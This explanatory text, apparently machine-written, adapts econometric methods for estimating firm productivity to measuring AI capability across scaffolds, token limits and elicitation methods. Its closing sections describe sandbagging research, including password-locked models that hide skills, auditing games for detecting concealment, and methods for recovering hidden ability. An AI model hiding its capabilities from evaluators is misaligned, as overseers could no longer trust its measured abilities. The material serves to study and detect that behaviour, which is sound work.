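An analyst could try to infer the models' capability by inverting OpenAI's decision to pause. The pause suggests that OpenAI thought the models were capable enough to cause harm if they got out of bounds. But such a decision also depends on the models' propensity to break the rules and on how much risk the company will accept, so the analyst can't determine how capable they are from the pause alone.

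## Testing and correcting a policy inversion

A policy inversion works only if a firm's observed choices reveal its productivity exactly. Doraszelski and Li devised a test of this assumption that uses the same yearly records as the inversion, and ways to correct the estimates when the assumption fails. The corrections can recover how labour and capital affect output, but generally not how productive any one firm is.

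### What last year's records should not add

Suppose a factory buys few materials this year after buying a lot in each of the previous five. If purchases depend only on productivity and on things the economist observes, its productivity must have fallen, and its history is irrelevant. But if purchases also depend on hidden changes in demand, the factory may just be in a temporary slump, and its history is a reason to think it is more productive than this year's purchases suggest.

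The test looks for this effect of history. As before, let x_t be everything the economist uses in step one to predict output. If x_t reveals productivity, then

E[y_t | x_t, x_{t−1}] = E[y_t | x_t]

so last year's observables don't improve the prediction of this year's output. To check, the economist fits

y_t = ψ(x_t) + βx_{t−1} + e_t

where ψ is a flexible curve, and tests whether β is zero.

The simple policy d = ω − c shows when the test works. Suppose productivity, ω, has a variance of 4, and the hidden constraint, c, is unrelated to productivity and has a variance of 1. Suppose also that 80% of a firm's lead or lag in productivity carries over to the next year. The table gives the weights in the best linear guess of this year's productivity.

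| Hidden constraint | Weight on this year's choice | Weight on last year's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| New and unrelated each year | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 80% carries over each year | 0.80 | 0 |

If the constraint changes at random each year, last year's choice is useful and the test can detect the problem. If the constraint is exactly as persistent as productivity, the test misses it. Last year's choice then helps predict this year's, which the economist already knows, but doesn't help show how much of this year's choice is due to productivity and how much to the constraint. An exact match is unlikely in real data with several kinds of choice, but an economist still learns more from a rejection than from a pass.

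Doraszelski and Li ran the test on Spanish manufacturing firms from 1990 to 2006, in ten industries with 147 to 317 firms each. Their observables were capital, labour, materials and the prices of output, labour and materials. They tried seven combinations of estimation method and curve in each industry and rejected invertibility at the 5% level in all 70 cases. They describe the margin as wide, though p-values in one industry reached 0.046.

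Adding firms' own reports of whether their market was in a slump, stable or expanding removed five of the 70 rejections, all in two industries. This suggests that hidden demand is part of the problem, but that one survey question doesn't capture most of it.

They also rejected invertibility in US manufacturing data from 1958 to 2018, whether or not they included investment. The data cover whole industries, so they are weaker evidence about firms. Even if each firm's purchases revealed its own productivity, an industry's total purchases might not reveal its average productivity.

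The test can reject even when nothing about productivity is hidden. It will do so if past inputs help to predict errors in this year's recorded output, and it can do so if the curve is too simple. Doraszelski and Li think an overly simple curve is unlikely to be the cause, because their equations explain at least 99% of the variation in output among the Spanish firms. That is only partly reassuring, since much of this variation presumably comes from firms' size, and a curve can fit size well while missing subtler differences.

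### Next year's capital

Step two requires certain variables, which economists call "instruments", to be uncorrelated with unexplained output. They include last year's inputs and this year's capital. This year's capital causes the bias because it may reflect productivity that step one missed.

Doraszelski and Li's first correction is to include every step-two instrument in step one. Step one already includes last year's inputs, so the main addition is next year's capital. The manager has already chosen it, and that choice contains information about current productivity.

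The earlier example had two factories with identical records and productivities of 6 and 4. Step one predicted 5 for both, and the more productive one ordered extra machines. Suppose that, among all factories with the same records, productivity averages 5.6 for those that ordered extra machines and 4.4 for the rest. Adding next year's capital to step one changes the predictions for the two factories to 5.6 and 4.4. Each is still wrong by 0.4, but the errors now average zero within both groups of factories. Factories with more capital therefore no longer have more unexplained output on average.

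This is enough to remove the bias when productivity follows the linear process g(ω) = ρω. As before, unexplained output at the true coefficients is

ξ_t + ε_t + ρζ_{t−1}

By construction, step one's prediction error, ζ_{t−1}, averages zero at every value of the variables used in step one. If those variables include this year's capital, capital is uncorrelated with all three terms. This holds even when the prediction is poor, provided the economist has enough data to estimate it accurately.

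The correction works only if the manager orders machines before learning ε, the unforeseen part of output. Otherwise next year's capital would partly depend on ε, and step one would include some of ε in its estimate of productivity.

### When productivity follows a curve

Prediction errors don't cancel exactly if the law of motion is curved. Suppose g(ω) = 0.1ω². The factories with productivities of 6 and 4 should have productivities of 3.6 and 1.6 next year, an average of 2.6. If step one predicts 5 for both, the economist expects 0.1 × 5² = 2.5, which is too low by 0.1.

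With this law, the gap is 0.1 times the variance of the prediction errors. If that variance is 1 for all factories, the economist's estimate of g will be 0.1 too high everywhere, and the coefficients on labour and capital will still be right. But if the variance is 1 among factories with little capital and 3 among those with a lot, the gaps are 0.1 and 0.3, and the economist may credit the difference of 0.2 to capital.

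Including the instruments in step one still removes most of the problem when the errors are small. Let ω̂ be the predicted productivity, so that ω = ω̂ + ζ. Then

g(ω) = g(ω̂) + g′(ω̂)ζ + remainder

The middle term is usually the largest source of error, and it averages zero at every value of the instruments. Doraszelski and Li call this a first-order bias correction. They also show that the remaining error in the step-two condition, averaged over firms, is at most

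τ × Var(ζ)

where τ is the largest absolute value of g″, the curvature of the law of motion. In the example, τ is 0.2 and the variance is 1, so the bound is 0.2, compared with an actual gap of 0.1. Halving the typical prediction error cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound doesn't directly limit the error in the coefficients, which also depends on how the instruments vary.

Economists can reduce Var(ζ) by adding observables to step one, especially ones related to demand, such as prices and market shares, but each addition makes the prediction harder to estimate from a limited sample.

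### Tolerating noise in step one

Doraszelski and Li therefore modify step two to make it less sensitive to this noise. Let ŷ be step one's estimated prediction of output and h the contribution of inputs. The modified version of unexplained output is

y_t − h_t − g(ŷ_{t−1} − h_{t−1}) − g′(ŷ_{t−1} − h_{t−1})(y_{t−1} − ŷ_{t−1})

The last term is new. Suppose g has a slope of 0.8 and noise makes ŷ too high by 0.3. The g term is then too high by 0.24 and the new term is too low by 0.24, so the errors cancel.

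If g is linear, ŷ cancels, and the economist can subtract ρ(y_{t−1} − h_{t−1}) without step one. If g is curved, small errors in ŷ have almost no effect, but large ones still matter. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. It lets economists use machine-learning methods in step one and calculate the usual standard errors in step two, as long as the error in ŷ shrinks faster than N^(−1/4) as the sample size N grows. With 16 times as much data, for example, the error must fall by more than half.

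### Simulated firms

Doraszelski and Li tested these corrections on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 5,000 firms observed for 20 periods. Firms faced different demand, which the simulated economist couldn't observe, so invertibility failed. The economist wanted to estimate the average markup, which is a firm's price divided by the cost of making one more unit. The true average log markup was 0.25, or a price about 28% above that cost.

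The table shows the average error in the estimated log markup. A dash means that the study doesn't report the combination.

| Productivity process | Step-two equation | Usual step one | Next year's capital added | Output price added too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Original | −0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Curved | Original | −0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Curved | Modified | – | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Curved, larger hidden differences | Original | – | 0.57 | −0.03 |
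| Curved, larger hidden differences | Modified | – | −0.13 | 0.00 |

With the usual method and a linear process, the estimated log markup was about −0.24, which implies that the average firm priced its output about 21% below the cost of producing an extra unit. Adding next year's capital almost eliminated this error. It also corrected the estimated persistence of productivity, which had been about 0.51 instead of 0.70.

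The fourth row shows that adding capital isn't always enough. With larger differences in demand and productivity, the estimate was still too high by 0.57, a larger error than the uncorrected ones in the milder simulations. Observing the output price helped more than modifying the equation did.

The modified equation helped most when a neural network made the step-one predictions. When next year's capital was included, it reduced the mean squared error of the log markup from 0.0214 to 0.0022.

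These results are probably better than an economist would get in practice. Each simulated dataset has 100,000 observations, whereas the Spanish industries have about 1,200 to 2,500. Simulated machines last only one period, so next year's capital responds fully to this year's productivity. The step-two calculation also used weights based on the true coefficients, which an economist wouldn't know. Even so, in the harder simulation with every correction applied, a test that should wrongly reject the true coefficients in about 50 of 1,000 datasets rejected them in 205.

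Doraszelski and Li also suggest measuring how sensitive the estimated coefficients are to errors in step one. In one simulation, the sensitivity was 0.16 for a coefficient with a bias of 0.13, but only −0.07 for another with a bias of −0.49. A large value is a useful warning, but a small one doesn't rule out a serious bias.

### What the alternatives assume

These corrections assume that the hidden factor affects a firm's choices but not its later productivity. This assumption fails if, for example, firms with strong demand spend more on research and become more productive as a result. *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation* (Doraszelski and Li, 2025) allows productivity to depend on a second hidden factor in this way.

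Their method needs a source of variation unrelated to productivity, such as a chance change in the price of materials. Among firms with similar capital, past inputs and past prices, those facing a lower price will buy more materials. Comparing their output with that of the other firms shows the effect of the extra materials. In simulations, the earlier corrections overestimated the log markup by 0.13, and the new method reduced the error to 0.05 with a simple curve and nearly to zero with a more flexible one. The new method recovers the effect of materials but not the law of motion, and it is less precise than the earlier corrections if the simpler assumptions are true.

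Another approach uses two choices that each reflect productivity and a different hidden factor. Hu, Huang and Sasaki (2019), in *Estimating Production Functions with Robustness Against Errors in the Proxy Variables*, suggest this year's investment and next year's materials. Suppose each choice equals productivity minus its own constraint, where productivity has a variance of 4 and each constraint has a variance of 1, as before. Each choice then has a variance of 5, but their covariance is 4 because they share only productivity. The economist can use this covariance to work out how much of the variation comes from productivity, which is impossible with one choice. But if the same bank refusal reduces both choices equally, their covariance is 5, and the economist will wrongly conclude that there is no constraint.

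Hu and colleagues also provide a different test of the standard model, based on the flaw that Ackerberg and colleagues found in the first step of the older methods. If the standard model is right, the data shouldn't be able to rule out any value for labour's effect in that step. Chilean manufacturing data did rule out zero, so Hu and colleagues rejected the model.

Using managers' forecasts avoids the need to invert a choice. Norris Keiller and colleagues subtract the contribution of expected inputs from expected output to find the productivity a manager expects next year, then work back to this year's. The estimate still works if a firm buys too many materials by mistake. But the firm's forecasts must be consistent with how inputs really affect output, and higher productivity now must always mean higher expected productivity later. Managers must also report a range of possible outcomes with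 probabilities, because the calculation uses logarithms and a single expected figure isn't enough. Errors in reported forecasts bias the basic method, though an extended version can handle moderate ones.

Dynamic panel methods skip step one and use last year's actual output in place of the prediction. With a linear law of motion, this gives the same equation as Doraszelski and Li's modified version. Norris Keiller and colleagues say the standard version needs at least three consecutive years of data per firm and assumes a stability that young, fast-growing firms may not have.

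Firms may also have permanent differences in productivity. In *Olley and Pakes-style Production Function Estimators with Firm Fixed Effects*, Lee, Stoyanov and Zubanov give each firm its own constant in the law of motion for productivity. For example, if 80% of productivity carries over each year, a firm with a constant of 0.4 will approach a productivity of 2, and one with a constant of 0.2 will approach 1. New firms in Chile and Denmark seemed to settle at different levels, depending on how productive they were in their first year. Leaving out the constants can bias the estimates, especially for capital. The method still assumes that a firm's choices reveal its productivity, so it doesn't correct for hidden demand or credit limits.

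| Method | Main assumption | Fewest consecutive periods per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected inversion | Hidden influences on choices don't affect later productivity | 2 |
| Generalized control function | Some variation in inputs is unrelated to productivity | 2 |
| Two proxies | Different, unrelated hidden factors affect the two choices | 2 |
| Managers' forecasts | Forecasts reflect productivity and the true effect of inputs | 1 |
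| Dynamic panel | Productivity follows a linear process | 3 |
| Firm-specific constants | Choices reveal productivity exactly | 3 |

### Correct coefficients don't reveal each firm's productivity

An economist who knows the exact effects of labour and capital can estimate a firm's productivity in two ways:

y_t − h_t = ω_t + ε_t

ŷ_t − h_t = ω_t − ζ_t

The first estimate subtracts the contribution of inputs from actual output, which leaves productivity plus luck and recording errors. The second subtracts it from predicted output, which removes the luck but also omits any productivity that can't be inferred from the observables. If invertibility holds, ζ is zero and the second estimate is exact. If it fails, the corrections keep ζ from biasing the coefficient estimates, but the second estimate of each firm's productivity is still off by that firm's ζ.

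In the simulations of the generalized control function, productivity and luck have the same variance. An economist who ranked the productivity of two randomly chosen firms by output minus the contribution of inputs would therefore get the order wrong a quarter of the time, even if they knew the coefficients exactly.

Luck mostly averages out across firms, so the same data can show accurately whether, for example, exporters are more productive than other firms. Several years of records can also improve the estimate for a single firm if its luck doesn't carry over from year to year. But productivity changes, so old records gradually become less relevant.

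This matters for AI because people usually want to know what a particular model can do. An analyst could correctly estimate how much an extra million tokens adds to output on average and still have only a rough idea of any one model's ability.

### From firms to models

Economists' corrections deal with hidden influences on choices. A bank's refusal to lend changes how many machines a factory has, but not how much it can produce with a given number. Many constraints on AI models affect both the choice and the output. A safety filter may lead a customer to delegate fewer tasks, and it also blocks some answers on the remaining tasks. Subtracting the contribution of inputs would then leave ability minus the filter's direct effect, plus luck. None of the corrections removes that direct effect. Adding benchmarks has the same limitation, since it can't separate a model's ability from a limit that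 lowers all its scores equally.

There are also too few models. With six observables, a curve with every term up to the fourth degree has 210 coefficients, while thirty models observed for four quarters would give only 120 observations. A second-degree curve has only 28 coefficients, but simpler curves are more likely to cause a false rejection.

An analyst could study customers instead, since a large provider has thousands. That might give a good estimate of how tokens and staff time affect output. But the hidden productivity would then be that of a customer using a model, so it would depend on the customer's skill and tasks as well as the model. If 10,000 customers all use the same three models, the analyst still has only three models to compare.

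A model's ability usually changes little after release unless its developer updates it. If the hidden constraint varies from month to month, this stability helps the test, because each month's choice is a fresh measurement of the same ability. But models have short lives, so a safety filter or a missing tool may stay the same for a model's whole life. Past choices then contain the same error as current ones, and the test fails to detect the constraint.

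Treating a family of models as one firm, and each release as a new period, would give a longer history. But many families have only a few generations, and a new training method can make one generation's ability a poor predictor of the next's. Three releases would barely meet the minimum for some of the methods in the table, and even then the analyst would need many such families.

The models that stay in use are also a selected group. Utamaru (2026), in *Selection Bias and Identification in Production Function Estimation*, explains the equivalent problem for firms. Firms with more capital can survive with lower productivity, so among the survivors, capital looks less useful than it is. Similarly, a provider might keep a weak model because it is cheap to run but withdraw an equally weak one that is expensive. Among the remaining models, cost would then look like a better guide to ability than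 it is.

The usual correction for selection among firms controls for each firm's chance of survival. This can fail because it may leave no variation in capital from which to estimate capital's effect. Utamaru instead uses changes in demand that occur after a firm commits its capital but before it decides whether to close. In Japanese food processing, this raised the estimated effect of capital from 0.258 to 0.328. Across 177 industries, the average change was only 0.015 and was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so selection may matter a lot in some industries and little in others.

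### The smallest useful dataset

The test needs records of both past and current conditions, but published evaluations often omit even the token limit. A provider or a large employer could collect better data. It would need to record the following every month for each customer or team.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| Completed work that passes a check independent of the model | Measures output |
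| Tokens and staff hours used | Measures inputs |
| Number, type and difficulty of tasks delegated | Gives the choice to invert |
| Computing capacity or staff already committed for next month | Plays the role of next year's capital |
| Model version, scaffold, token limit, tools, permissions, refusals and price | Accounts for known constraints |
| Whether the team stopped using the model, and why | Helps to correct for selection |

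The basic test needs at least two consecutive months of data from each team. If the observables include next month's commitments, the test needs records of those commitments for both months. The smallest Spanish samples had almost 150 firms and about 1,200 observations, which is a rough guide to the scale needed. The teams should do similar work under similar rules, because the test assumes that they share a policy. Asking staff for probabilistic forecasts of next month's output and inputs would add evidence that doesn't depend on how they choose tasks.

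If last month's records still improve the prediction of this month's output, delegation and the recorded conditions don't fully reveal productivity. Adding one condition at a time and repeating the test might show which ones matter, as the question about market conditions did for the Spanish firms. Passing the test would be weak evidence, especially if the scaffold or safety filter stayed the same throughout, because someone has to vary a condition to separate its effect from the model's ability.

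## Bounds, controlled variation and models with a known hidden skill

An analyst of published scores is limited to the conditions other people chose, but an evaluator who runs the tests can test every model in every scaffold. This is called a crossed design, and it guarantees that the scaffold has no association with the model (f = 0 in the omitted-variable formula).

### Four cells instead of two

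In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested every combination of two question formats and two ways of running a model. Five models answered each question directly and through a scaffold that gave the whole question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. The table shows how many of the 1,100 answers in each cell counted as safe or correct.

| | Direct | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
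| Multiple choice | 772 (70.2%) | 772 (70.2%) |
| Open-ended | 843 (76.6%) | 837 (76.1%) |

The four cells together show that the 6-point difference between the top-left and bottom-right figures comes almost entirely from the format. An analyst who had only those two figures, the first from a published benchmark and the second from a real application, could easily attribute the difference to the scaffold.

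The experiment can't separate the effect of format from the effect of scoring method, because the two always changed together. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a second language model judged the open-ended ones. A crossed design can separate only the effects of conditions that the evaluator varies independently.

Varying the scaffold can also reveal differences that an average hides. In the study's main experiment, a scaffold that splits each question into parts lowered the average safety score by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These scores mostly measure propensity, but average capability scores can hide opposite changes in the same way.

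### More tasks or more scaffolds?

An evaluator who can afford a fixed number of runs has to decide how to spread them. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models:

reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/n_T + V_MS/n_S + V_E/(n_T n_S))

Here n_T is the number of tasks and n_S is the number of scaffolds. V_M is the variance of the models' underlying abilities. V_MT measures how much models differ in which tasks suit them, and V_MS measures the same for scaffolds. V_E covers everything else. A reliability of 1 means similar tasks and scaffolds would give the same ranking, and 0 means the ranking is noise.

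Suppose V_M is 1, V_MT is 1, V_MS is 0.5 and V_E is 3.3. Running 100 tasks in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.65. Adding tasks without limit raises it only to 0.67, because the V_MS term stays at 0.5. Running 25 tasks in each of four scaffolds also takes 100 runs per model but gives a reliability of 0.83.

Hardy and colleagues applied this approach to 22 agent benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems (a model in a particular scaffold), but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability for models by at most 0.097. A leaderboard can therefore be a good guide to which agent to buy even if it doesn't reliably show which model is more capable.

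Some of the estimates for individual benchmarks must be weak, because the leaderboard data lack many combinations of model and scaffold. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, the data contain 13 models and two scaffolds but only 14 combinations, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their statistical method can produce an estimate in such cases but can't make up for the missing comparisons.

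Terminal-Bench 2.0 has a better structure because every model was run in one common scaffold, and other teams added results from their own scaffolds. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) used all these results to split each agent's ability into a model part and a scaffold part. The model parts correlated at 0.974 with abilities estimated from the common scaffold alone. This is encouraging, but some agreement was inevitable because both estimates used the common-scaffold results and each model had only about three scaffolds.

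### Only the conditions tried

A crossed design provides little evidence about conditions it doesn't include. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that scaffold engineering alone can't repair the weaknesses they saw in agents' reasoning, but they tried only two scaffolds, and a third might have done much better.

Averaging helps only if the conditions are roughly a sample of the ones the evaluator cares about. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes error that shrinks as the evaluator adds test items or prompt wordings from error due to a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, which remains however many items there are. The evaluator should therefore either try several methods or report how much the choice matters.

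Evaluators can also overestimate how many conditions they have sampled. An experiment that combines six wordings of one prompt with six of another has 36 combinations but only 12 wordings. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) reports that treating such combinations as 36 independent draws raised its reliability coefficient from 0.257 to 0.629.

Testing ten models in every combination of five scaffolds and four token limits, with three attempts at each of 100 tasks, would take 60,000 runs. If the token limit doesn't change how the agent works, evaluators can run only the highest limit and calculate the scores at lower limits from those runs, which cuts the total to 15,000.

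Testing only some combinations of scaffold components also reduces the number of tests needed. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) built all 32 scaffolds that five optional components allow and ran a small model in each. Adding up the components' separate effects predicted performance in left-out scaffolds better than a formula that also included interactions between pairs. If that were generally true, far fewer than 32 scaffolds would be enough. But the paper tested one model on one set of questions, so the result does not show whether another model would gain from the same components.

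### Ranking two models from bounds

An evaluator who can't vary a condition may still be able to put bounds on its effect. Suppose Model A scores 50 and Model B scores 60, and better elicitation could add anything from 0 to 30 points to each. Model A's best score is then between 50 and 80, and Model B's is between 60 and 90. Model B could be ahead by as much as 40 points or behind by as much as 20, so the evaluator can't tell which model's best score is higher.

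Let g_A and g_B be the two gains. Model B's lead is

10 + g_B − g_A

An evaluator who assumes that the two models' gains differ by no more than 5 points can conclude that Model B leads by between 5 and 15 points. To conclude only that Model B leads, the evaluator can make the weaker assumption that Model A's gain doesn't exceed Model B's by 10 points or more.

This assumption determines which model ranks higher, but not how capable either one is. If a safety policy applies to any model that can score 70, either model might still be above or below that threshold. To find out, an evaluator would need a limit on each model's gain rather than on the difference between the gains.

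Some comparisons need no extra assumption. A third model that scores 15 could reach at most 45, so it ranks last whatever the other two could reach. Reporting that the third model is last and the other two are unranked is more honest than printing a full ranking.

Whether a 5-point limit is reasonable depends on the benchmark and the constraint. When McFadyen and colleagues raised token limits above typical published levels, scores rose by 0.3 ± 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro and by 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so a 5-point limit looks safe for the first benchmark but not the second. It would have failed badly in the GAIA experiment, where the same change of scaffold raised Gemini's score by 17 points and lowered Haiku's by 9.

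Chance widens the range further. If each score has a margin of error of 4 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 5.7 (the square root of 4² + 4²). Model B's lead of 5 to 15 points then widens to a range of about −1 to 21, so it is again uncertain which model is ahead. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but not the uncertainty that comes from elicitation.

Better elicitation can raise the lower end of an interval, since any genuine improvement shows what the model can do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that an evaluator needs a large sample to measure average performance but not to find the best an agent can achieve. It suggests letting a person help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill, such as a broken server. One success is then enough to show that the agent can do the task, though not how often it would succeed.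 The evaluator has to make sure that the helper didn't do any of the work that tests the skill.

The upper bound of an interval is harder to lower, because a failed attempt to elicit better performance doesn't prove that the model can't do better. The 30-point limit in the example is usually based on gains that other models have made, and it can be wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor cite METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions.

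### Forecasting a large budget from a small one

Token limits are a special case because performance at smaller budgets may indicate performance at larger ones. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks with 100,000 tokens and 30% with 1 million. At least four kinds of curve pass through both points.

| What stays constant with each tenfold increase in tokens | 10 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Each gain is half the previous one | 35% | 37.5% |
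| The failure rate falls by the same proportion (a power law) | 39% | 46% |
| The success rate rises by the same number of points (log-linear) | 40% | 50% |
| The logit rises by the same amount (an S-curve) | 42% | 56% |

The smaller runs can't distinguish between these curves. A run at 10 million tokens would help to rule out the first, but the other three predictions differ by less than 4 percentage points there, and by 10 at 100 million. The log-linear curve must also fail eventually, because it would predict a success rate above 100%.

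The ceiling is usually the hardest thing to estimate because a curve can flatten and then rise again, as in the ten-task example. Something similar happened with The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a pass-or-fail score would have stayed at zero below that number. Counting how many of its 32 steps a model finishes shows progress earlier, which is a good reason to record partial credit.

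A flat stretch in the curve may also come from the test itself. McFadyen and colleagues note that a cap on turns, a time limit or poor handling of long conversations can stop a score from rising even when the model has tokens left. Extrapolating such a curve predicts how the model would perform under the same limits.

In its mid-2026 results, AISI named forecasting from smaller runs as an open question and said it was developing methods. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) is a relevant check on such forecasts, although it concerns training rather than the tokens a model spends on a task. It removed layers from small language models, retrained them, and used short trial runs to forecast how much mathematical ability would return. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, the fitted curves for two models levelled off at 0.10 and 0.04, but with longer training the models reached 0.29 and 0.34.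 For a third model, the curve predicted full recovery, but the result was 0.58.

The same method's forecasts were much too low twice and much too high once. The trial runs were small (60 test items for each ability, and one run each), and larger ones might have produced better forecasts. A close fit to the low-compute runs is clearly not evidence that a forecast is right.

An evaluator can test a forecasting method on models that already have results at large budgets. The evaluator hides all results above 1 million tokens, forecasts the score at 50 million, and compares the forecast with the real score. Repeating this for ten models gives a rough estimate of the method's usual error. That estimate may be too low for the next model, because on some benchmarks newer models have gained more from extra tokens than older ones did.

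### Tests with a known answer

With all these methods, nobody can check the estimate because nobody knows the model's true ability. Researchers have tried to get around this by training a model to have a skill and hide it, then measuring how much of the skill an elicitation method recovers.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained models to do their best only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker one. The password gives the researchers an answer key, so they can calculate

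recovery = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 20 without the password and 60 with it, and an elicitation method raises the score without the password to 50, the method has recovered 75% of the hidden skill.

The main elicitation method was fine-tuning, or further training, on correct answers. On tasks that required a long answer, such as writing code, a single example was often enough to recover most of the skill. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Examples from a weaker model recovered less, no matter how many were used, which matters when a model's skill exceeds that of any available demonstrator. Training only on whether answers were right or wrong still recovered most of the coding skill, but it worked less well on mathematics because the locked model hardly ever produced a correct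 solution to reward.

Recovery can also exceed 100%. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, two of which hid skills, and another team tried to identify those two. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration fully recovered the hidden skills. It raised one model's score on a set of hacking exercises by about 35 points, whereas the password had raised it by only 13, a recovery of about 270%. The training must have taught the model something or brought out ability that the password didn't.

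Honest models improved too, some by 10 points. On tic-tac-toe, elicitation clearly added a skill: most models rose to nearly 100% because the opponent always played the same way and a model could win by copying the demonstration. These gains made it hard to tell which models had been hiding something, and the testers classified only two of the five correctly even with training allowed. Subtracting an honest model's gain from a suspected model's gain would help only if both learn equally from the same example.

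Two studies from August 2026 recovered skills by changing a model's internal activity instead of retraining it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports recovery of 90% to 101% on held-out questions, but only partial recovery for one model family on a code-generation test. A random change of the same kind recovered nothing, so the improvement didn't come from just disturbing the model. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) reports that a similar method succeeded in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The median makes the results look better than they were because it doesn't reflect how badly the other five runs went.

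### What a high recovery rate means

If a method recovers all of a model's hidden skill, the method may be good or the skill may have been easy to recover. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a test model should resist simple elicitation and that researchers should verify that it still has the skill. The table shows why both requirements matter.

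| Test model | If the method recovers the skill | If the method fails |
|---|---|---|
| Has the skill and gives it up easily | Weak evidence that the method works | Strong evidence that it doesn't |
| Has the skill and resists | Better evidence that the method works | Evidence of the method's limits |
| Has lost the skill | The method taught it | No evidence either way |

Finke and colleagues found that most earlier test models belong in the top row, at least when an evaluator can train them further. Their own model searches code for flaws, and they check that it keeps its skill by searching its private reasoning for the right answer. They also want a test model to hide only what its overseer couldn't have found alone, because a model that fails at everything is easy to catch. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) offers a public set of models that keep simpler secrets,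 so researchers can compare methods on the same cases.

It is doubtful that artificially hidden skills are much like natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues list several differences. A password is a very simple rule, while a real model's performance may depend on its circumstances in complicated ways. They also trained their models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill unusually easy to elicit. And a password shows only what the right prompt could bring out, not what a model could do with better tools.

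Greenblatt and colleagues partly tested whether hiding a skill late in training makes it unrealistically easy to recover. In an experiment with very small models, those that had hidden the skill from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as those that learned to hide it afterwards, though still only a small number. This suggests that hiding a skill late exaggerates how easy recovery is, but not enormously, at least for a simple task.

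The difference affects how much a negative result should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous skill, and a method that never raises a false alarm finds nothing. If the method detects 85% of hidden skills, as in the 28 of 33 runs, the chance falls to about 2%. If it detects only half of natural ones, the chance is still about 5%. The known-skill test measured the 85% rate, but it doesn't show whether that rate or the lower one applies to natural hidden skills.

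Evaluators can get closer to natural cases by using models whose ability people underestimated by accident. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points on the public ARC-AGI-3 games when OpenAI improved the harness's memory, and nobody had trained it to hide that ability. An evaluator could start from the weaker setup and see how much of the gain a standard elicitation procedure finds. This would test whether the procedure can find ability known to be there, though Sol might be able to do better still.

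### What a later analyst needs

Most of the corrections in the preceding sections are possible only if the evaluator kept the right records, and an average score is rarely enough. The table lists what an evaluator should publish for each run, or once for the whole evaluation if an item doesn't vary between runs.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, reasoning setting and test date | Matching the score to the right model |
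| Scaffold code, prompts, tools and memory rules, and who wrote any task-specific parts | Judging whether the scaffold revealed ability or added it |
| Limits on tokens, turns and time, and whether the model knew them | Comparing scores at the same budget |
| Tokens used at each success, and why each run ended | Drawing a curve and handling unfinished runs |
| Safeguards in force and every refusal | Calculating upper and lower bounds |
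| Feedback given, number of submissions and which one counted | Converting a best answer into a first answer |
| Result of every attempt at every task, including technical faults and rule-breaking | Rescoring under different rules and measuring chance |
| How many prompts and scaffolds the evaluator tried, and on which tasks | Allowing for luck in the reported best |
| Why each model got the conditions it did | Judging whether constraint and ability are correlated |

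McFadyen and colleagues similarly recommend reporting capability as a function of the compute a model is allowed to use, and stating the other choices made in the test.

Analysts can't tell from records alone how much a condition lowered a model's score. If every run in an evaluation had the internet switched off, a later analyst will know that the score needs correcting but not by how much. When evaluators change a tool, a token limit or a scaffold, they should therefore run some models under both the old and the new conditions. Testing several models, from weak to strong, would show how much the correction varies between them.
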